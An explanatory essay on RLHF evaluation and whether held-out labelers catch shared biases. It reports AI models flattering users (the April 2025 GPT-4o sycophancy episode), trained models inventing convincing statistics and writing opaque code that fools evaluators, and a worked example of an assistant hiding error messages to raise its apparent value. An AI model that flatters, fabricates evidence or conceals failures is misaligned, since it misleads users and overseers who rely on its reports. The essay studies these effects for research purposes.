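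Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68. Different people supplied the two ratings, so one person's overall impression can't have affected both. Still, the correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the higher ratings, since people may perceive a good answer as a confident one. The error counts are stronger evidence because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on its tone.

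Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF exploits this. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call this result preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. If the effect is real, a policy can raise its win rate with both training and held-out labelers by sounding more assertive, without becoming more accurate.

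### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). In existing human preference data, they found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one.

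That preference data was Anthropic's collection of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, so its judges were training labelers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later analyzed the same collection and two others and found a weaker pattern. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Labelers therefore do not favor flattery everywhere in ordinary preference data, and an experiment is needed to establish whether people like undeserved flattery.

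*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a flattering or a critical reply. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering reply was GPT-4o's own, and the critical one was a rewrite that kept its style but followed the forum's arguments.

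In the third experiment, participants chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified (the flattering condition) or unjustified (the critical condition). The table gives the difference between the two conditions on 7-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
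|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated flattering replies higher in every experiment, and in the first and third they also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Judging by the interval around the difference, the live-chat ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, someone who chatted with the flattering model would give a higher rating than someone who chatted with the critical one about 59% of the time. Two groups of labelers who reacted this way would agree that the flattering model was better.

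These participants also came from Prolific, not from a developer's labeling team, although some may have given feedback to ChatGPT as ordinary users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a separate experiment with a similar outcome. Agreeable models made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, and people afterward rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They still judged the sycophantic responses to be better quality.

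The size of the preference is less certain than its direction, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. They found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers asked about ambiguous conflicts, but the critical model condemned whatever the participant had done, so some participants may have marked it down for being unfair. The imagined disputes avoid much of this problem, because a crowd of outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

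### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the same preference when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

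Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers and usage seemed to show that they liked the model. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, though none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, experienced model designers who try out each new version, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

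OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 because the users had responded well to it. By April 27, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

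The users in the A/B test may not have been held out, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it excluded people whose earlier clicks had supplied the new reward signal. Even if all of them were new users, one of the test's measures was clicks, which the model had already been trained to get.

Testing the update only on users who had given no feedback would probably have changed little, though. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and if even a small fraction of them gave feedback, no individual's taste could have noticeably influenced the reward. The update's success with test users therefore can't have come from overfitting to a few people. A better explanation is that many users liked agreeable answers, a preference that a completely separate sample of users would have shared.

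Besides being new to the model, the expert testers differed from the users in that they knew OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, and judged the model partly by it. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI published no win rates from the A/B test and called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, so it is unclear from this episode how much each change contributed.

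### When a shared preference counts as a bias

People may like these features because they make answers better. A longer summary can cover more of the original post, a list can make instructions easier to follow, and someone who is right deserves to be told so. If nearly everyone prefers a feature, a developer needs a reason beyond disapproval to call that preference a bias.

Whether a shared preference is a bias or part of quality depends on the developer's standard. A long answer may suit a student who wants each step explained but not someone reading on a phone. Under OpenAI's final instructions for InstructGPT, a labeler who rewards padding or agreement with a false premise is making a mistake, even if most other people would do the same.

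The statistical adjustments on comparison sites can't show whether people prefer length itself or the quality that can come with it. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational, and that a step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. In such cases, adjusting for length removes some real quality along with any reward for padding. The 5 points that OpenAI removed from its summarizer's win rate may likewise include better coverage, since its researchers thought the right length depended partly on how much a summary should cover.

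Later results are just as hard to interpret. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's rating and the median length of its answers was 0.78 before the style adjustment and 0.72 after it. Either the models that wrote more were also better, or the adjustment missed part of the effect. *What Wins a Vote?* adjusted its ranking for formatting. If formatting is only decoration, this should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability, but the adjusted ranking was slightly further from every such test, though none of the differences was statistically decisive. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search-assisted models for style by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

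Experiments can better isolate the effect of presentation by changing it while keeping the content fixed. The cleanest example is the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They showed participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. Participants who were told that a person had written the replies rated their quality 0.64 points higher. Since the words were the same, the difference can't reflect anything in the replies.

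Arena found a comparable effect in 2026 in one type of vote, where people favored the answer on the left. A policy can't exploit this bias because it has no control over which side its answer appears on, and random placement keeps the bias from favoring either model. Bold text and flattery are more of a problem because the policy controls them.

Some suspected biases are weak in such experiments. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite replies in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendlier tone had no significant effect of its own on rated quality. Participants rated replies higher when the replies told them they were in the right, so making a model sound less warm would probably do little to reduce the appeal of flattery.

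Other features, such as length and hedging, can't be varied without changing the content somewhat. A writer can't triple an answer's length without adding facts, explanations or padding, and "this is probably safe" makes a weaker claim than "this is safe". Hosking and colleagues handled this by counting errors separately, so they could check whether people judged correctly as well as which answer they liked. But even an experiment that holds content fixed can't show that a preference for bold text is mistaken, because bold text may help readers find what they need.

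To test whether labelers' preference for bold text is a bias, researchers could give people the same instructions with and without bold text, then measure how quickly and accurately they complete the task. If bold text wins votes but doesn't help people do the task, the preference is a bias by any standard based on usefulness. If it does help, adjusting win rates to remove its effect makes them a worse measure of quality.

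Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring an outcome by asking participants about repairing the conflict and analyzing messages that participants wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. So the flattering replies, which people rated higher, made them less likely to make amends.

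Interpreting even this evidence requires a judgment about which outcome is good. A reply that discourages an apology is probably bad advice where outsiders agreed that the person had behaved badly, but in an ambiguous conflict it might spare someone from apologizing for nothing. The researchers also measured intentions and imagined messages right after a single interaction, not whether the relationships recovered. Following people for months would show whether they did, but developers would still have to decide how much weight to give a user's comfort when it conflicts with the other person's interests.

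## Errors that labelers in both groups miss

Labelers can want the same thing as the developers, such as a correct answer, and fail to notice that they didn't get it. This differs from a preference for flattery, where labelers get what they like even if it does them no good. Held-out labelers will tend to miss the same errors as training labelers if both groups have the same few minutes, the same gaps in their knowledge or the same partial view of the work.

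Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that labelers approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, called the false-positive rate. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half the answers are correct, and labelers approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 60%. If training raises the share of correct answers to 75%, approval rises to 70%. But approval also rises to 70% if the share of correct answers stays at 50% and the wrong ones become convincing enough that labelers approve 60% of them. A reward model trained on approvals rewards both changes equally, and held-out labelers working under the same limits will approve 70% of answers either way. In the earlier breakdown of a labeler's score, the approval gained from more convincing wrong answers is part of the shared bias b, although it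 comes from mistakes rather than taste.

If one labeler in five notices a kind of mistake, answers that contain it still lose some comparisons because of it, and the reward model can learn to score them lower. The danger is greatest with errors that almost no labelers notice, because the comparisons then give the reward model almost no evidence that those errors are bad.

### A summarizer that learned to copy

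Ziegler and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their 2019 summarizer, which copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its output to human-written summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They liked an even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the text, slightly better.

Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but the instructions didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so the labelers had some reason to prefer them. The authors checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For the supervised model, which paraphrased and often swapped names, the counts were 8 and 19.

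Labelers also preferred copies to human-written summaries, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying because this was a very easy and quick way to work. The researchers admit they failed to detect and penalize this. New labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, which made it hard to catch poor work in time.

In the paper's main text, labelers agreed with the authors 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% on summaries, while the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The paper also contains the 44% and 38% given earlier. On either set of figures, the labelers were often judging something other than what the authors had in mind. A second group with the same instructions and the same reason to work fast would probably have found the same shortcut.

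### New evaluators who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to count how often people approved false answers.

In the first task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, in which three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

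The researchers trained one supervised model for each task and then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For questions, a general reward model learned from the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena.
- A task-specific reward model, also for questions, learned from judgments that people had made in an earlier study of AI debate.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

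To judge the results, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork for the questions and 20 computer science or electronic engineering students for the programs. After a training phase, they dismissed those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, which left 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 for the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own test cases. They didn't know which model they were judging, and they earned more when they were right.

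The table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions or problems per task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

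Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The last column covers only items that both models got wrong, so it compares the models on the same items but can't be combined with the other columns.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few easily misled people don't account for the results. The increase was significant in a test that counts each evaluator as a single observation, which avoids the clustering problem described earlier. For programs, which only ten people judged, the result was borderline (p = 0.049). Lower effort doesn't explain the increase either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

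The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument thoroughly in three minutes. Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often visibly flawed. For example, some defended one answer and ended up at the other. Afterward, the arguments were more consistent and the model invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

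After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests but passed all three that an evaluator wrote. The evaluator rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, because its clear structure exposed a missing condition.

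### Whether the evaluators were held out

As far as the paper shows, the people who evaluated answers to the questions had not supplied training data for the reward models. That data came from Arena visitors and participants in the debate study, and Wen and colleagues describe no overlap with the 35 evaluators from Upwork. The separation is less clear for the programs. No evaluator's verdict entered the reward, but the researchers modeled the reward on how the study's own subjects tested programs in the pilot, so the policy could have exploited the testing habits of the people who later judged it.

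The training labelers never judged the finished models, so the study doesn't measure agreement between the two groups. Its results on the questions show that people who supplied none of the training data can approve a model more often after training, even though the training made it no more accurate. In an InstructGPT-style comparison, their higher approval would count as a favorable result.

### A dispute over the cause

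Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may account for much of this result. In the code, they found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut each passage given to the policy during reinforcement learning to roughly 480 tokens, and 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

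In Chandna and colleagues' reruns of the original setup, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Since it could not answer more accurately, it could only increase its reward by arguing better.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model that reasoned step by step, and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. Even without the passages, though, they did not see reward rise while accuracy fell, so the original pattern also depended on something else in the setup.

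The programming task had a similar but smaller flaw. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. That fairly describes many labeling jobs, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't mention this design choice and presents the setup as standard RLHF. Their criticism is a strong reason not to treat the size of the effect as typical. However, they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The bugs affect how the convincing wrong answers were produced, but they don't change the finding that new evaluators accepted them.

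*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study of misleading language, adds a little evidence that training can raise ratings without improving honesty. RLHF pushed the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%. On a product-recommendation benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. But neither measure shows whether evaluators could tell right answers from wrong ones.

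### When evaluators see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze mathematically what RLHF learns from people with a limited view. Their evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, and considers the different events that could have produced it. The evaluator then judges the observation by the average value of those events, weighted by how likely each one seems:

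apparent value of an observation = sum over possible events of (believed probability × true value)

RLHF trains the policy to maximize this apparent value. The model assumes a single evaluator with fixed goals, so the policy can't overfit to individual preferences, and any harm comes from the evaluator's limited view.

In one example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program. The second installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11 points, and a failure that appears in the log is worth −4. The assistant can also add a command that hides error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user would rather know about it. Stopping after installing the driver is worth 1 point.

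A hidden failure and an early stop leave the same log, in which only the driver appears. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, the apparent value of that log is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install, errors visible | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install, errors hidden | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
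| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, evaluators comparing two failed installations will choose the hidden failure over the visible one 88% of the time, compared with 27% if they could see everything that happened. Adding more evaluators who see the same log and are equally suspicious of it would not change the 88% rate.

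More suspicious evaluators would prefer the honest policy if they believed that the probability of a hidden failure, given a silent log, was above 5/6. At 90%, for example, hiding errors has an apparent value of 3.3, compared with 3.5 for the honest policy. Held-out labelers can therefore expose this kind of error if they know something about the system that the training labelers didn't.

In a second example, the evaluator is too suspicious of a silent log, so the assistant produces long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that the learned policy must show at least one of the two if the same events always produce the same observation and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is.

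Telling the training algorithm exactly what the evaluator could see and believed led to the best policy in three of four test cases, but not in the case above. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can't determine from the evaluator's choices how much each kind of installation is worth.

### Answer keys, tools and experts

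The most direct way to find these errors is to check answers against an answer key. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than before. Few customer prompts have an answer key, but developers could mix some questions with known answers into a held-out comparison. They could then report f for each group before and after training, because a rise in f would indicate a problem that a win rate doesn't show.

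Giving evaluators more time can have the same effect, since QuALITY's answer key comes from people who could read for as long as they liked. Tools help when they expose the error. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site for comparing AI-written code, where two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and chose the better output. They agreed with the original users' votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time, so by this measure the experts agreed with each other about as often as with the users. But the evaluators in the APPS study could also run programs, and faulty programs often passed their tests.

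Experts help most where ordinary labelers do not know enough to recognize a mistake. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated AI answers with low medical accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

Experts and beginners can agree on which answer is better without noticing the same errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' advice about medicines with a chatbot's in 70 cases. Evaluators at all three levels preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. On a chance-corrected measure similar to κ, their agreement was 0.943 on which answer was better but only 0.486 on which answers contained factual errors. Experts found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, beginners in 32 and advanced evaluators in 23. The physicians' answers were so much better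 that missing some errors didn't change the choice, but it easily could when comparing two similar models.

Experts and general readers sometimes rank the same outputs in opposite order. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 experts with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare passages by trained writers with AI passages. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers favored the AI passages for writing quality, choosing them in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. If a developer had trained a model on the general readers' choices, held-out general readers would have judged it a success, but the experts would have disagreed.

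This may be a difference in taste, since there is no answer key for which passage is better. General readers also hardly agreed among themselves about quality (κ = 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers). Experts' judgments can also change when a model stops producing the signs they look for. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the gap between expert and lay preferences on writing quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 points after developers fine-tuned the AI on particular authors' work. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which experts had recognized AI text. We can't tell from the experts' new votes how much of the change came from better writing and how much from the loss of those clues.

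## What the two groups have in common: recruitment, instructions and tools

Developers usually recruit held-out labelers from the same places as training labelers and give them the same work. Ouyang and colleagues hired both InstructGPT groups from the same vendors, had them use the same interface, and probably gave them the same final instructions. The training labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the held-out labelers may well have been too. Neither group had written the prompts or could see why a customer wanted an answer.

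All of this can contribute to the shared bias b in a labeler's score. Suppose b has three parts, which come from the instructions, from the kind of people the vendors recruit, and from tastes that nearly everyone has:

b = b(instructions) + b(pool) + b(everyone)

If both groups have the same instructions and come from the same pool, all three parts cancel when their grades are compared. If the held-out labelers work from different instructions, the first part no longer cancels:

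training grade − held-out grade = (ū − v̄) + (b(training instructions) − b(held-out instructions))

If the held-out labelers also get different instructions, a gap between the two groups could reveal a bias that comes from the instructions, but the gap could also come from the training labelers' individual preferences. Each additional difference between the groups allows the comparison to detect more biases but makes it harder to tell which one caused a gap.

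### Hedging on instruction

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedges on simple questions, a fault that may have begun with an instruction to labelers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It then listed factors such as the cannonball's weight, followed by several possible outcomes, with the pumpkin's complete destruction last. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode.

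The researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit what one doesn't know. They suspect that labelers therefore tended to reward hedged outputs, and that the reward model learned this preference. They offer this as a partial explanation and report no test of it.

An instruction given to both training and held-out labelers might shift the two groups' preferences in the same way. In an invented example, a policy hedges needlessly on 30% of prompts and the baseline never does. On those prompts, labelers with the instruction choose the policy's answer 65% of the time, and people who have never seen it do so 40% of the time. On all other prompts, everyone prefers the policy 70% of the time. The policy's win rate is then 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.70, or 68.5%, among labelers with the instruction, and 61% among people without it. Held-out labelers with the instruction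 will also report 68.5%, so comparing them with the training labelers won't reveal the 7.5 points that come from the instruction.

InstructGPT's held-out labelers may not have had this instruction, since the paper's excerpt from the final instructions doesn't mention epistemic humility. If the final instructions left the rule out, the training labelers had more reason to reward hedging than the held-out labelers did, and the comparison could have shown part of the effect. But if the model hedged needlessly on only 5% of prompts, the preferences in the example would produce a gap of 1.25 points, too small to see on the published graph.

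### Comparing labelers with researchers

In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, the second group of judges was the researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* defines the goal as summaries that are as good as possible in the researchers' judgment. The researchers had little time to make comparisons, so they hired labelers. On pairs of summaries by one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the reward model's training data, the researchers estimate that labelers agreed with them 73 ± 3% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

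This comparison can reveal labelers who apply their own standard, such as those who seem to have rewarded copying in the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues. The summarization team had that study in mind when it decided to work more closely with its labelers. Some of the remaining disagreement came from differences between individual labelers. When the team used the majority choice of three labelers instead of one, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

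Comparing labelers with researchers can't reveal a preference that the labelers learned from the researchers, and these researchers taught their labelers a great deal about how to judge summaries. New labelers practiced on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers. The high agreement therefore comes partly from selection and coaching.

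Discussion alone can greatly increase agreement. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. If InstructGPT's held-out labelers joined the training labelers' chat room, they could have come to agree with the training labelers just by hearing how others had settled the hard cases.

### New people with shorter instructions

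*WebGPT* comes closer to testing the instructions. It evaluated a model that used a web browser to write 64 answers to each question and submitted the one its reward model scored highest. In the main evaluation, judges compared the submitted answers with answers that contractors had written using the same browser. The judges followed the procedure used to collect the reward model's training data, rating how trustworthy the cited sources were and marking how well those sources supported each claim. Each comparison took about ten minutes. The judges preferred the model's answers 56% of the time.

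For a second evaluation, the researchers hired new contractors who did not know the detailed instructions. They compared the model's answers, stripped of citations, to the highest-voted answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Following brief instructions, they judged which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful overall. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time.

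The two groups judged the model against different competing answers, so we can't conclude that the new contractors liked it more than the trained judges did. The researchers trust the 69% result less than the 56%. The contractors had so little guidance that it is hard to know what they were rewarding, and differences in style could have revealed which answers came from Reddit. Many questions on the forum also receive only a few low-effort answers.

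Even so, this evaluation could have exposed a bias that InstructGPT's held-out comparison could not. WebGPT's regular labelers judged whether reliable sources or common knowledge supported a claim, without doing their own research. The researchers warned that this encourages the model to pick sources labelers will find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence. The new contractors saw no sources and were instructed to check any claim that wasn't obvious with a search engine. If the model's appeal had depended mainly on persuasive citations, these contractors should have liked its answers much less.

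The result would have been easier to interpret if the new contractors had compared the best-of-64 answers with the supervised model's answers. The regular labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers in that comparison 68% of the time, so the difference between the two groups' win rates would have shown how much the gain depended on the regular labelers and their instructions.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and write that they "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" (quoted in Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). They chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and banned a small number for very poor work.

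Without a written definition, labelers' ideas of harmlessness can differ more. Much of that variation is individual preference, which averages out in a large pool, whereas a developer's definition would influence everyone in the same direction. If a held-out group then agreed with the training labelers, the reason couldn't be that both had learned the developer's definition. Labelers could still have learned from each other or from the researchers, since Anthropic ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases.

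### People in five countries

Changing the instructions doesn't change which population the labelers come from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey accompanies Community Alignment, a public dataset of choices that people in those countries made between model outputs. The survey suggests how much a group's nationality might matter, though it doesn't test a policy on held-out labelers.

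Each participant read 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for advice on public speaking, and chose one of four answers to each. One answer was a model's default reply, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values. In most cases, these three varied along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

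Preferences varied widely within every country, but the distributions were similar across countries, and the two scales did not explain differences between countries. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and nonpolitical. Each person's position is an average over many prompts, so two countries could look alike on these scales and still disagree about particular answers. Populations can differ sharply on other tasks. For example, labelers in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed only at about chance level on which faces showed contentment. For ordinary chatbot requests, though, a held-out group from another country might expose less than expected.

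The survey also points to another thing every group of labelers shares, the set of outputs they can choose from. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only about 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

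At that rate, at most about 8% of pairs of outputs would offer a choice between a traditional answer and another kind. If 70% of one population and 30% of another picked the traditional answer in those pairs, the policy's win rate would differ between the populations by only about 3 points, and only if the same model always gave the traditional answer. If the policy and the baseline gave it equally often, the two populations would produce identical win rates. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Such outputs would give a held-out group more opportunity to disagree, but they would not be typical of what users see.

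### What each comparison could reveal

| Evidence | What changes | What stays the same | Bias it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: training and held-out labelers | individuals, screening | vendors, interface, probably instructions | individual preferences, effects of screening |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: labelers and researchers | role, closeness to the project | the researchers' own standard | labelers' shortcuts and misunderstandings |
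| *WebGPT*: new contractors | individuals, instructions, citations, competing answers | kind of question | dependence on detailed criteria or on citations |
| Bai and colleagues: undefined terms | freedom to interpret the task | crowdworkers, discussion channel | none by itself, but it removes the developer's definitions |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues: five countries | population, language | prompts, answers on offer | preferences particular to one country |

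Developers could separate the main causes by hiring two held-out groups from the same vendors to judge the same pairs of outputs as the training labelers. The first group would have the original instructions, and the second would be asked only to choose the answer they would rather receive. A gap between the training labelers and the first group would suggest overfitting to labelers, and a gap between the first and second groups would show the effect of the instructions. In the hedging example, the win rate would be 68.5% among both the training labelers and the first group, and 61% among the second. A third group, recruited elsewhere and also asked only to choose the answer they would rather receive, would test for preferences specific to the vendors' labelers.

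This would be expensive, since detecting a four-point gap reliably can take about 80 labelers per group. The short request might also lead people to judge less carefully, so developers would need to include some questions with known answers to tell whether labelers were using a different standard or making less effort.

### Chatbots and AI judges

Training and held-out labelers may also get help from the same chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. That figure is for written answers, so it may not hold for people who only compare outputs. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect labeling. In the study, 410 people tagged excerpts from community conversations by theme. Those who saw the suggestions adopted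 enough of them to change the overall distribution of tags, and the model scored significantly better when graded against those tags. If held-out labelers consulted the same chatbot as the training labelers, the two groups could agree because both adopted its suggestions.

Using language models as judges instead of people doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on about 5%, compared with 0.6% if they were independent. By the design-effect formula used for repeated judgments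 from one labeler, the three provide as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models was only 0.07, so a more varied panel can help.

### Three roles for labelers

Whether a shared instruction is a bias depends on what a developer wants from labelers. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for them. Labelers can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Agreement between training and held-out labelers means something different in each role.

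Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category, citing its researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If the aim is to extend the researchers' judgment, the influence of shared instructions isn't contamination, because the instructions describe what the model should learn. The held-out result then looks quite strong, since even unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labelers.

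On this view, though, the researchers are the final judges, and agreement between two groups of labelers can't show that either group understood the researchers. For example, the researchers considered the model's hedging a mistake, even though it may have come from their own instruction, and they noticed it by reading the model's answers themselves. Comparing labelers directly with researchers, as the summarization project did, is a better test of whether labelers are extending the researchers' judgment.

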